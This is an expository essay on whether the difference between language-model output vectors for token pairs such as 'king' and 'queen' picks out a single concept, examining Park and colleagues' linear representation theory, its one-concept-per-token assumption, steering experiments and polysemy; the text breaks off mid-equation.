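# Polysemy and the one-concept-per-token assumption in linear representations of language models

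## Tokens, output vectors and words with several meanings

Language models compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and much of the research on how these models work is about what the vectors represent. One common idea is that a concept corresponds to a direction. To find the direction for a change from male to female, a researcher can subtract a model's vector for "king" from its vector for "queen". Ideally, whatever the two words share (royalty, being a noun, being English) cancels out, and the difference in sex remains.

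The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" may reflect more than gender. Both words also name playing cards and chess pieces, and they begin with different letters. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, raised this as an objection to the leading formal account of concept directions, by Park, Choe and Veitch (2023). In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues assume that the output "king" always implies the value "male". To work out what the difference represents, one has to know which vectors are involved, since a model has more than one kind, and where the context enters the calculation.

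### From a context to a next-token probability

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark (Svozil, 2026, *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*). The tokenizer replaces each token with an integer, which only identifies a row in a table of learned vectors. Token 7193 is no closer in meaning to token 7194 than to token 20. The row is the token's input vector, and it is the same wherever the token occurs.

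The model uses the input vectors to compute a hidden state for every position in the text, which it then updates layer by layer. In a transformer, the design behind today's leading models, self-attention is the step that brings in context. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (Grindrod, 2026) describes this step for philosophers. The model multiplies the current vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys of the positions available to it (in a text-generating model, the earlier ones and itself), turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average the value vectors. The average goes into the new hidden state at that position. Each layer does this in many parallel units called heads; GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 heads in each of its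 96 layers.

The prediction comes from the last hidden state. In the notation of Park and colleagues, $x$ is the context and $\lambda(x)$ is the hidden state that the final layer produces at the end of it. The model also holds a second learned vector for each token $y$ in the vocabulary, the output vector $\gamma(y)$. The dot product $\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)$ is the token's logit, and the probability of the token grows with the exponential of the logit:

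$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))$$

To get probabilities that sum to one, the model divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary. This operation is the softmax. The sum is the same for every token, so it drops out when one compares two of them. What remains is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

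The difference between two tokens' output vectors, multiplied by the last hidden state, therefore gives the log-odds of one token against the other, whether or not the difference represents a concept. If the product for "queen" minus "king" is 2, "queen" is about 7.4 ($e^2$) times as likely as "king", regardless of the other tokens' probabilities. Only these differences affect the probabilities, because adding the same vector to every output vector changes all the logits by the same amount.

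Nothing in the equation refers to sex. After a sentence about a monarch, the log-odds may well depend mostly on whether the monarch is a man or a woman. In a chess commentary, they depend on which piece is about to move, even though the vector in the brackets is the same.

### Where context enters

The hidden state is the only vector introduced so far that varies with context. *ICA Lens* (2026) illustrates this with four occurrences of "bank" in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, in a passage that mentions both a bank with vaults and the bank of a river. The four vectors are identical at the input and separate as the layers add context. The vector for one of the river occurrences becomes a mixture of components for water, location, posture and outdoor space.

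Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through three models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The hidden states for different meanings were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved partly back together in the late layers, but the next-token predictions the researchers derived from these states differed most at the end. They also ran a patching experiment, transplanting internal values from one run of a model into another, and concluded that the small late differences directly determine the output. Two hidden states can therefore be similar by the usual measure, the cosine of the angle between them, and still lead to quite different predictions.

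All this concerns a word that is already in the text. The hidden state at "bank" is used to predict what comes after it. When "bank" is a candidate for the next token, the model scores it with a fixed output vector, $\gamma(\text{bank})$, and context enters only through $\lambda(x)$. A paragraph about loans and a paragraph about rivers can both lead to a high logit for "bank", but the model computes both logits with the same $\gamma(\text{bank})$, however well it separates the senses of words in its input.

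Output vectors are also easy to confuse with input vectors, partly because some models use one set for both, which is called weight tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2, Google's BERT and Gemma among the tied models, and Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 among those with two sets. In the Qwen3 family, models up to 4 billion parameters use tying, and those from 8 billion have separate vectors. Smaller models generally seem more likely to use tying, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) likewise describes it as standard in many small and medium models, including Llama-3.2.

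In untied models, where the input and output vectors are separate, the two sets have little in common. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's input vector with its own output vector in an untied version of OLMo-1B and found an average cosine of 0.012, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Even after they fitted the best linear map from one set to the other, the average reached only 0.574. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, also found the two sets largely orthogonal in several untied models. *Rethinking Weight Tying* (2026) points out that a single direction can therefore correspond to different tokens depending on which set it is compared with.

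In tied models, the shared vectors resemble an untied model's output vectors more than its input vectors. When Lopardo and colleagues aligned the vectors of a tied OLMo-1B with those of the untied version, the match was 0.719 for the output vectors and 0.525 for the input vectors. The two versions had somewhat different training data, so tying may not explain the whole gap, though the output match was also higher in a second pair of models. A regularity among input vectors, such as one relating "king" and "queen", therefore need not hold among output vectors, and the log-odds equation holds only for output vectors.

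### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in their vector spaces. Park and colleagues found three versions of it in use. In the first, the differences between paired words, such as "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king", are parallel. In the second, a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on hidden states, can measure how probable a concept's value is. In the third, called steering, adding the right vector to a hidden state changes one concept in the output and leaves the others alone. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form already has counterexamples, such as models that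 represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the failed case is not one of the features the hypothesis covers. Lee, Canby and colleagues would rather tie each claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. This seems right, and it also suits a dispute about what one pair of tokens expresses.

The idea goes back to word analogies. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, trained a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model, on 320 million words of broadcast news and examined its input vectors. They reported that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector very close to "queen". They then wrote 8,000 grammatical test questions such as "see is to saw as return is to what?" To answer each one, they scaled the vectors to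 equal length, computed "saw" minus "see" plus "return", and took the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. The best version got 39.6% right, while guessing would have scored a small fraction of a percent. They also remarked that in a high-dimensional space one word can take part in several relations at once, so "king" can be related to "queen" in one way and to "kings" in another.

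Later results have been less clear-cut. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, had a reported accuracy of 75% on analogy tests but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark from 2016. Guha repeated the "king" calculation on the input vectors of a modern language model. After he excluded tokens containing "king", "woman" or "women", the 40 nearest tokens included "queen" and "girl", but "queen" was not first. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so this is far from chance, and Guha counts it in favour of the hypothesis. The result is still much weaker than the equation usually quoted. All of these results are about input vectors or stand-alone word vectors. Park and colleagues extend the idea to output vectors.

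### Polysemy, homonymy and polysemanticity

In linguistics, a word is polysemous when it has several related senses. Grindrod's example is "book", which can mean a physical object that falls on someone's toe or a text that is its author's greatest. Homonyms have unrelated meanings but share a spelling and pronunciation, like the "bank" that lends money and the "bank" of a river. People process the two kinds of word somewhat differently, so the distinction matters for psychology, but it matters much less for a model's vocabulary, where "book" and "bank" each have a single entry if the tokenizer keeps them whole. Svozil therefore uses "polysemy" broadly, for any word form with more than one sense, which is convenient when discussing output vectors. "King" is polysemous even under the narrow definition, since the card and the chess piece are both named after the monarch.

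The vectors show traces of this sharing. Grindrod looked up the nearest neighbours of "rock" among BERT's token vectors. The closest are "rocks" and "stone", followed by a mix of "metal", "pop", "punk", "boulder" and "cliff". The vector for "rock" is therefore near words for both geology and music, with "metal" belonging to both groups. BERT is one of the tied models, so it also uses these vectors on the output side.

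Apart from word senses, a token can also be ambiguous because tokenizers build rare words out of reusable pieces. Suppose a vocabulary has no entry for "carnation" or "carburettor" and the tokenizer starts both with "car". The three words have no meaning in common, but the output vector of "car" has to yield a high logit whenever any of them comes next. A context about flower arranging could then make "car" likely even if it doesn't involve vehicles. The token "king" has the same problem if a tokenizer uses it to begin "kingfisher".

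Polysemanticity, unlike polysemy, is a property of parts of a model rather than of words. A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in an image classifier. Researchers sometimes study polysemanticity and polysemy together. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) uses words with several senses to test sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking hidden states down into features that each respond to one thing. In its experiments, the word senses became easier to separate starting around the sixth layer.

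The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks. Because the angles are not exact, the features interfere with one another, and one active feature looks like a slight activation of others.

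Output vectors are crowded in a similar way. Guha puts typical vocabularies at 30,000 to 130,000 tokens and the vectors at 768 to 8,192 dimensions. "King" would be ambiguous even without this crowding, because a model with a separate dimension for every feature would still have only one output vector for the monarch, the card and the chess piece.

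## How two tokens are used to define a concept direction

Park and colleagues start with pairs of output vectors, such as those for "king" and "queen", and derive a vector that a researcher can add to a hidden state to make a model prefer female words to male ones. Most of the steps are short algebra about tokens, which holds whatever the tokens mean. They rely on the one-concept-per-token assumption when they move from this algebra to a claim about a concept.

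### Concepts and counterfactual pairs

Informally, a concept is anything about a text that can vary on its own. A sentence can change from French to English without changing its meaning, or from describing a man to describing a woman while staying in English. Park and colleagues model a concept as a latent (unobserved) variable $W$. The context $X$ influences $W$, which influences the output $Y$. After "The ruler of the kingdom is a", the context might make male somewhat more probable than female, and the value of $W$ then helps determine the next word. For simplicity, they consider only concepts with two values, 0 and 1, and they order the values, so that male⇒female and female⇒male are opposite directions.

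Setting $W$ to 0 or to 1 while holding everything else fixed gives two outputs, $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$, called a counterfactual pair. The concept male⇒female has many such pairs, including ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen"), and the theory treats $(Y(0), Y(1))$ as a random draw from them.

Nothing so far connects $W$ to words that a researcher can look up. Park and colleagues make the connection in one sentence, where they assume that "the value of concepts can be read off deterministically from the sampled output". Their example is that the output "king" implies $W=0$. Written as a formula, the assumption is that each concept has a function $w$ from tokens to values such that

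$$P(W = w(y) \mid Y = y,\, X = x) = 1 \quad \text{for every context } x.$$

The function $w$ takes only the token as its input. The context can make "king" more or less likely, but once the model has produced "king", the context no longer affects whether $W$ is male. A token can express several concepts at once, since "king" is also English and lower-case. The assumption is only that each value is the same wherever the token appears. Some tokens, such as "the", have no value for male⇒female. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief et al., 2026), a later paper from the same group, handles these by sorting the vocabulary into counterfactual pairs and neutral tokens.

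The assumption is convenient because it lets a list of word pairs specify a concept. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) need a stronger version in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They describe each next token by a string of binary concepts and assume that different strings always give different tokens, so the token determines the values of all the concepts. They adopt this for simplicity, since it guarantees that every concept has pairs of tokens that differ in that concept alone. This is a big simplification, because if every combination of values needs its own token, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has room for only 14 concepts.

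### The measurement theorem

The output-side concept direction, which Park and colleagues call the unembedding representation, is a vector $\bar\gamma_W$ such that every counterfactual pair satisfies

$$\gamma(Y(1)) - \gamma(Y(0)) = \alpha\,\bar\gamma_W \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0.$$

The differences all point in the same direction but can differ in length. If a vector with this shared direction exists, it is unique apart from its length.

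The measurement theorem states that this direction predicts which member of a pair the model will choose. Suppose it is known that the output is one of $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$. The logit of a probability $p$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$, and with only two possible outputs, $1-p$ is the probability of the other one. So for any hidden state $\lambda$,

$$\begin{aligned}
\operatorname{logit} P(Y=Y(1) \mid Y \in \{Y(0),Y(1)\}, \lambda) &= \log\frac{P(Y(1)\mid\lambda)}{P(Y(0)\mid\lambda)} \\
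&= \lambda\cdot\big(\gamma(Y(1))-\gamma(Y(0))\big) \\
&= \alpha\,\lambda\cdot\bar\gamma_W .
\end{aligned}$$

The second line comes from cancelling the shared sum in the softmax formula, and the third applies the definition of $\bar\gamma_W$. The factor $\alpha$ depends on the pair but not on the context. For "king" and "queen", the second line is the log-odds equation from the previous section, $\lambda\cdot(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king}))$, which holds exactly in every context.

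The variable $W$ does not appear on the left-hand side, which contains only tokens. To get from tokens to the concept, let $\pi$ be the probability of "queen", given that the output is "king" or "queen". Then

$$P(W=1 \mid Y\in\{\text{king},\text{queen}\}, x) = \pi\,P(W=1\mid \text{queen}, x) + (1-\pi)\,P(W=1\mid \text{king}, x).$$

Under the one-concept-per-token assumption, the two conditional probabilities on the right are 1 and 0, so the expression equals $\pi$, and the log-odds of the tokens are also the log-odds of the concept. In a context where neither word indicates sex, both conditional probabilities are 0.5. If the token log-odds are 2, $\pi$ is about 0.88, but the probability of female is 0.5, as it would be for any other value of $\pi$. The theorem still holds in such a context, but the token log-odds no longer measure the concept.

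Another, smaller gap is that the theorem compares two words within one pair, whereas finding the probability that the output is female at all requires pooling many pairs. Park and colleagues allow $\alpha$ to differ between pairs, for example between "king"/"queen" and the French "roi"/"reine". When it does, the pooled log-odds are no longer exactly linear in the hidden state, although they still have the right sign. In a 2026 paper, Park and colleagues introduce a condition, concept-factorizability, under which the odds are the same for every pair. In a chess commentary, the odds of "queen" against "king" would then have to equal the odds of "mother" against "father". They accept that the condition may not always hold in practice.

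Park and colleagues suggest that $\bar\gamma_W$ might be an ideal linear probe. An ordinary probe picks up anything that correlates with its target in the training data, so if French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French could partly respond to sex. A direction computed from word pairs avoids this because it uses no training texts. This advantage depends on the pairs differing consistently only in the target concept, since any other consistent difference also becomes part of the direction.

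### From measuring a concept to steering it

Steering requires a vector to add to the hidden state, and the right vector need not be $\bar\gamma_W$. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe and a steering vector are both stored as lists of $d$ numbers but behave differently under a change of coordinates. Multiplying all hidden states by an invertible matrix $A$ turns a steering vector $v$ into $Av$, while a probe $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ (multiplied by the inverse transpose) to give the same readings. Without further structure, there is no general way to convert one into the other.

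Park and colleagues therefore define a second direction, $\bar\lambda_W$, for hidden states. Moving a hidden state along this direction should change $W$ and leave other concepts alone. Some concepts cannot stay fixed when $W$ changes, so Park and colleagues first specify which ones should. Two concepts $W$ and $Z$ are causally separable if every combination of their values has a well-defined output. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable, because the four combinations give "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, because a word cannot change from English to both French and Russian at once.

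The definition of $\bar\lambda_W$ uses pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Let $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ be their hidden states. The second context should make female more probable without affecting any separable concept $Z$:

$$\frac{P(W=1\mid\lambda_1)}{P(W=1\mid\lambda_0)} > 1, \qquad P(Z\mid W,\lambda_1) = P(Z\mid W,\lambda_0).$$

The vector $\bar\lambda_W$ is a steering direction for $W$ if $\lambda_1-\lambda_0$ lies on its ray for all such pairs.

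These conditions concern the probabilities of concepts, whereas the model only provides probabilities of tokens. Park and colleagues bridge the two in their Lemma 2.4, which states that

$$\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_W > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_Z = 0.$$

Take $Z$ to be English⇒French and suppose that the output is one of the four royal words. The proof replaces the event "$W$ is male" with "the output is 'king' or 'roi'". Given that, it replaces "$Z$ is French" with "the output is 'roi'". The probability of French given male is now the probability of "roi" against "king", and its logit is $\alpha\,\lambda\cdot\bar\gamma_Z$ by the measurement theorem. Since this has to be the same at $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$, the difference $\lambda_1-\lambda_0$ is orthogonal to $\bar\gamma_Z$. The same kind of replacement for $W$ gives the positive product. (In their explanation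 of this step, Park and colleagues match $W=1$ with "king" and "roi", although they earlier gave "king" the value 0. The slip does not affect the argument.)

Both replacements depend on the one-concept-per-token assumption. If "king" can occur without $W$ being male, then "the output is 'king' or 'roi'" and "$W$ is male" are different events with different probabilities, and the proof fails.

The intervention theorem follows quickly from the lemma. After one adds $c\,\bar\lambda_W$ to the hidden state, the log-odds of "roi" against "king" are

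$$\alpha(\lambda + c\,\bar\lambda_W)\cdot\bar\gamma_Z = \alpha\,\lambda\cdot\bar\gamma_Z + \alpha c\,\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_Z,$$

and the last term is zero. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" contain $\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_W$ instead, which is positive, so they rise steadily with $c$. This calculation uses only the two dot products. One could drop the definition through contexts, define $\bar\lambda_W$ as any vector with those products, and still have a correct theorem about tokens: adding it raises "queen" against "king" and leaves "roi" against "king" unchanged. The assumption is what allows Park and colleagues to describe this as changing the sex and keeping the language.

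Even when applied only to tokens, the theorem describes an ideal case. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a counterexample in which three independent concepts share a two-dimensional space. Their directions cannot all be orthogonal to one another, so steering one concept disturbs another.

### The causal inner product

Pairs of contexts that differ in only one concept are hard to find in practice. Park and colleagues therefore compute $\bar\lambda_W$ from $\bar\gamma_W$, which requires an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

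The ordinary Euclidean rule has no special standing here. Suppose one multiplies every output vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every hidden state by $A^{-\top}$. All the products $\lambda\cdot\gamma$ stay the same, and so do all the probabilities, but the angles between output vectors change. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it cannot favour one set of angles over another. (Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent, the procedure that carries out the training, may still tend towards solutions in which independent concepts are nearly orthogonal.)

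A causal inner product is one under which the directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal. It has the form $\langle a,b\rangle_C = a^\top M b$ for a symmetric positive definite matrix $M$. The vector $M\bar\gamma_W$ then meets the lemma's two conditions, since it has a positive dot product with $\bar\gamma_W$ and a zero dot product with $\bar\gamma_Z$ for every concept $Z$ that is causally separable from $W$. Multiplying by $M$ therefore turns the measuring direction into the steering direction. The conditions single out one direction only if there are $d-1$ concepts separable from $W$ whose directions, together with $\bar\gamma_W$, span the whole $d$-dimensional space. Park and colleagues examined 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta in which $d$ is 4,096, so the existence of enough such concepts is an assumption of the theory.

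To find $M$, Park and colleagues imagine drawing a word at random from the vocabulary. Learning that the word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. In vector terms, they assume that $\bar\lambda_W\cdot\gamma$ and $\bar\lambda_Z\cdot\gamma$ are independent for separable concepts when $\gamma$ is the output vector of a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, although the proof only needs them to be uncorrelated. This narrows $M$ down to a family of matrices with $d$ free parameters. They have no principle for choosing within the family and take the simplest member, $M = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors. The steering vector is then

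$$\bar\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma_W .$$

The informal argument about a random word again relies on the one-concept-per-token assumption. A token drawn from the vocabulary has no context, so it can be male or female only if that value belongs to the token itself. But the formal condition involves only vectors, so one can check it without deciding what any token means. Park and colleagues checked it on all 32,000 tokens of LLaMA-2. They found no correlation between male⇒female and English⇒French, and a clear one between two concepts about verb endings, which are not separable. This check adds little to a direct test of orthogonality, because with $M=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$, the covariance of $\bar\lambda_W\cdot\gamma$ and $\bar\lambda_Z\cdot\gamma$ equals $\bar\gamma_W^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_Z$, which is the causal inner product of the two directions.

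In the direct test, most pairs among the 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal, but related concepts, such as verb forms or language pairs, often were not. The Euclidean inner product gave roughly similar results for LLaMA-2 but failed for Gemma-2B, a small Google model with tied vectors, where the causal inner product still worked. In 2026, *When Language Representations Interact* applied the same method to 28 language contrasts in three models and found the contrasts largely separable.

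Near-orthogonality is weak evidence, however. According to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, such results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces, and multiplying by the inverse covariance makes almost everything almost orthogonal. Lee and colleagues also cite work in which this step made random vectors nearly orthogonal without any causal separability. The non-orthogonality of related concepts seems to be better evidence, though it may partly result from arithmetic. "Accepts" minus "accept" and "accepted" minus "accept" share a term, and two such differences have a cosine of about 0.5 even if all three vectors are random. The strongest evidence for the framework is probably whether its directions predict and change outputs.

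### Estimating directions in LLaMA-2

With a real model, the differences for a concept are never exactly parallel, so Park and colleagues estimate $\bar\gamma_W$ as the average difference over all their pairs. They used 11 pairs for male⇒female, such as "actor" and "actress", and up to 63 for other concepts. When they left out each pair in turn and compared it with the average of the rest, 26 of the 27 concepts showed a common direction. The French⇒Spanish direction, though estimated only from word pairs, also worked as a probe that separated passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The male⇒female direction did not separate them.

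In an appendix, Park and colleagues describe two problems with using tokens as words. First, many words have no token of their own. LLaMA-2's tokenizer splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so "princess" has no output vector, and they leave out pairs such as "prince" and "princess". Second, tokens for whole words also occur inside other words. The French words "bas" and "est" are also the first pieces of "basil", "basin", "estuary" and "estrogen". Park and colleagues write that this second problem cannot be handled and that "it gives a lot of noise to our results".

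This is an admission that the one-concept-per-token assumption is false for some of the paper's own data, because the output "est" does not imply French when it is the start of "estuary". The admission covers only this reuse of spelling. The appendix does not discuss whole words with several senses, such as "king".

### Steering from "king" to "queen"

To test the intervention theorem, Park and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write sentence beginnings that "king" should complete, and kept the 15 for which "king" was LLaMA-2's most likely next word. They added $\alpha\,\bar\lambda_C$ to the last hidden state for various concepts $C$, raising the strength $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.4, and measured the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and of "King" against "king". The results matched the theorem's predictions. The male⇒female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" but did not change those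 of "King" against "king". The capitalisation vector raised the log-odds of "King" against "king", and the French⇒Spanish vector, irrelevant to both comparisons, left both roughly unchanged.

The 15 contexts provide less evidence than their number suggests. Adding $\alpha\,\bar\lambda_C$ to the hidden state changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by

$$\alpha\,\bar\lambda_C\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big),$$

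which does not contain $\lambda(x)$. The change is therefore the same in all 15 contexts and would be the same in any other. The contexts differ in their starting points, but as a test of how far steering moves the log-odds, they amount to a single measurement.

Park and colleagues selected the 15 contexts by the next token alone, and under their assumption "king" is male in all of them. One context is "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the", and two others are about lions. In the card context, a shift from "king" to "queen" could just as well be a change of card as a change of gender. The shift is the same size there as after "Long live the", so the experiment cannot distinguish between these two interpretations.

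The likeliest words overall are more informative, because they do depend on the context. These are the top five after "Long live the" as the male⇒female steering gets stronger (the underscore is one of the model's outputs):

| Strength α | Likeliest | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | king | King | Queen | queen | _ |
| 0.1 | Queen | queen | king | King | _ |
| 0.2 | queen | Queen | _ | lady | king |
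| 0.3 | queen | Queen | lady | woman | women |
| 0.4 | queen | Queen | lady | woman | women |

At 0.3, "king" drops out of the top five, and "lady", "woman" and "women" enter it. None of these three words begins with "q" or names a standard playing card, so the average over 11 pairs seems to represent mainly the difference in sex. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" alone could not have shown this.

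Park and colleagues give the same kind of list for two more contexts. After "The prince matured and eventually became the", "queen" is first from a strength of 0.3 onwards. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "queen" is never first, and the most likely word at 0.3 and 0.4 is "woman". In that second list, "her" is already fourth without steering, presumably because it begins "hereditary", and it is first at a strength of 0.2. Park and colleagues count "her" among the words that reflect the concept, which is right for the pronoun, but steering cannot make the pronoun more likely without also making "hereditary" more likely.

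Park and colleagues (2026) are more critical of this kind of test. They point out that "logit differences are not probabilities", because the log-odds of two words can stay constant while both lose probability to other words. They steered Gemma-3-4B, a more recent Google model, from base verbs to third-person forms in a sentence that ends "to build and". Adding a probe vector directly to the hidden state should have moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains", but along the way much of it went to unrelated tokens such as "to".

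Their alternative, dual steering, moves in small steps $\Delta\lambda$ that satisfy

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma\mid\lambda]\,\Delta\lambda = \varepsilon\,\beta_W,$$

where $\beta_W$ is a linear probe for the concept, $\varepsilon$ is a small number, and the covariance weights each token by its current probability. The 2023 steering vector has the same form, except that its covariance gives every token equal weight. The newer method therefore lets the steering direction vary with the context, and it preserved the probabilities of unrelated tokens better in their experiments. The theory behind it still sorts tokens into counterfactual pairs once and for all, so a token on the male side of a pair stays there in every context.

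## Why king and queen do not pick out a single contrast

Nguyen and Leng object that one pair of tokens can correspond to several concepts. For ("king", "queen") they list three: male to female, k-words to q-words, and one playing card to the card ranked just below it. (They later write the first as female to male without reversing the pair, so one of the two must be a slip.) All three fit the pair, and a researcher who has only the difference vector cannot tell which one it represents.

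### The argument in steps

Nguyen and Leng make the point in a few sentences. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A pair of tokens has one difference vector, which is the same in every context.
2. The pair "king" and "queen" has several readings.
3. Other pairs with these readings point in different directions, depending on the reading.
4. Therefore, the difference between "king" and "queen" does not fix a concept.

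Premise 1 follows from how the model computes logits, and anyone who plays cards can confirm premise 2. Nguyen and Leng do not state premise 3, but the conclusion depends on it. If every step down in card rank pointed in the same direction as every change from male to female, one direction would represent both, and it would not matter which reading a researcher had in mind.

One can support premise 3 without measuring any vectors. Suppose the difference between two other tokens, $a$ and $b$, were parallel to the difference between "king" and "queen", so that $\gamma(b)-\gamma(a) = c\,(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king}))$ for some $c>0$. Multiplying both sides by the hidden state gives

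$$\log\frac{P(b\mid x)}{P(a\mid x)} = c\,\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} \quad\text{for every context } x.$$

Now let $a$ be "queen" and $b$ be "jack", the next card down in rank. After a sentence about a princess who inherits the throne, a good model assigns "queen" a much higher probability than "king". By the equation, it would also have to assign "jack" a higher probability than "queen". Similarly, if "quick" minus "kick" were parallel to "queen" minus "king", the odds of "quick" against "kick" would rise whenever a female monarch came up in a text. No model with such vectors could predict English well, so premise 3 seems to hold for these readings.

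The same equation is a problem for Park and colleagues' definition of a concept direction, which requires the differences of all the concept's pairs to be exactly parallel. In a chess commentary, the odds of "queen" against "king" change with the position on the board. The odds of "woman" against "man" should not change with them, so the two differences cannot be exactly parallel. Polysemy is therefore one reason why the definition can hold only approximately for any set of pairs that includes "king" and "queen".

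A similar result exists for older word vectors. *Rotate King to get Queen* (2019) cites a proof that, for vectors that fit their training data perfectly, an analogy holds exactly over a set of word pairs only if a certain measure of how often two words occur together has the same value for every pair in the set, and also across any two pairs. Arithmetic on vectors trained on Wikipedia fails to solve most analogies between countries and their currencies. "King" and "queen" are also unlikely to meet the condition alongside "uncle" and "aunt", because "king" and "queen" occur together in texts about chess and cards as well as families.

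The argument therefore looks sound, but it concerns only what a single pair can establish. A model may well have a male-to-female direction that nobody could find from "king" and "queen" alone, because that pair has too many interpretations. Nguyen and Leng also have a separate complaint, that concepts such as truthfulness have no pair of single tokens at all. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes the same complaint about sycophancy.

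### Several senses or several differences

Nguyen and Leng's three readings involve two kinds of ambiguity. The card reading depends on the sense of the words, so it disappears once the text is clearly about monarchs. The k-word reading applies whatever the sense, because the monarch, the card and the chess piece are all spelled the same way. Nguyen and Leng's claim that the reading varies with the context is true of the cards, but context can only affect how much the spelling matters, as in a crossword clue that asks for a word starting with "q".

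Ambiguity of sense, or polysemy, occurs when the tokens have several senses and the contrast between them changes with the sense. A confounded contrast, as one could call it, occurs when the words differ in several respects at once, even if each has only one sense. For example, when "king" and "queen" both mean monarchs, they differ in the sex they refer to, but also in first letter, length and frequency. A simple test for polysemy is to fix the sense and see whether the rival reading goes away.

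A few more pairs show that the two problems can occur separately:

| Pair | Intended contrast | Does the contrast change with the sense? | What else differs in every sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| king, queen | male to female | Yes: sex, card rank or chess piece | First letter, length, frequency |
| he, she | male to female | Hardly | First letter, length, frequency |
| mole, moles | singular to plural | No: it is the same for animals, spies and skin marks | Final "s", length, frequency |
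| grandfather, grandmother | male to female | Yes: only "grandfather" is also a verb | Spelling, frequency |

"He" and "she" have almost no polysemy, but the contrast between them is still confounded because the words also differ in spelling and frequency. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used this pair as their basic measure of gender in word vectors, partly because the two words have fewer alternative senses than "man" and "woman".

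"Mole" is more polysemous than "king", yet "moles" is the plural of "mole" in every sense, so the contrast between them is unambiguous. Polysemy therefore causes trouble only when the senses of the two words don't correspond. "Grandfather", for example, is also a verb for letting someone stay under an old rule, a sense that "grandmother" lacks. Bolukbasi and colleagues, who give this example, note that one of their methods for removing gender bias makes the two words equally close to every neutral word, which also removes a legitimate reason to prefer "grandfather" after "to" in a text about regulations.

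The two problems can also be linked, because an extra sense can produce a difference in frequency. For example, the use of "grandfather" as a verb makes the word occur more often.

The difference between two word vectors also depends on how often each word occurs, which has nothing to do with meaning. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained GloVe word vectors on a large English corpus, then trained them again with every sentence containing "boy" included twice. This mainly changed how often "boy" occurred and left its contexts much the same. The difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". Its angles to the difference vectors for other gendered pairs also changed more than the angles among those other pairs. Repeating the experiment with "daughter" gave a similar result. These shifts are fairly small,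 but natural differences in frequency are often larger than the doubling tested here.

Output vectors must also contain something like frequency. Let $m$ be the average hidden state over a large collection of contexts. Then

$$m\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

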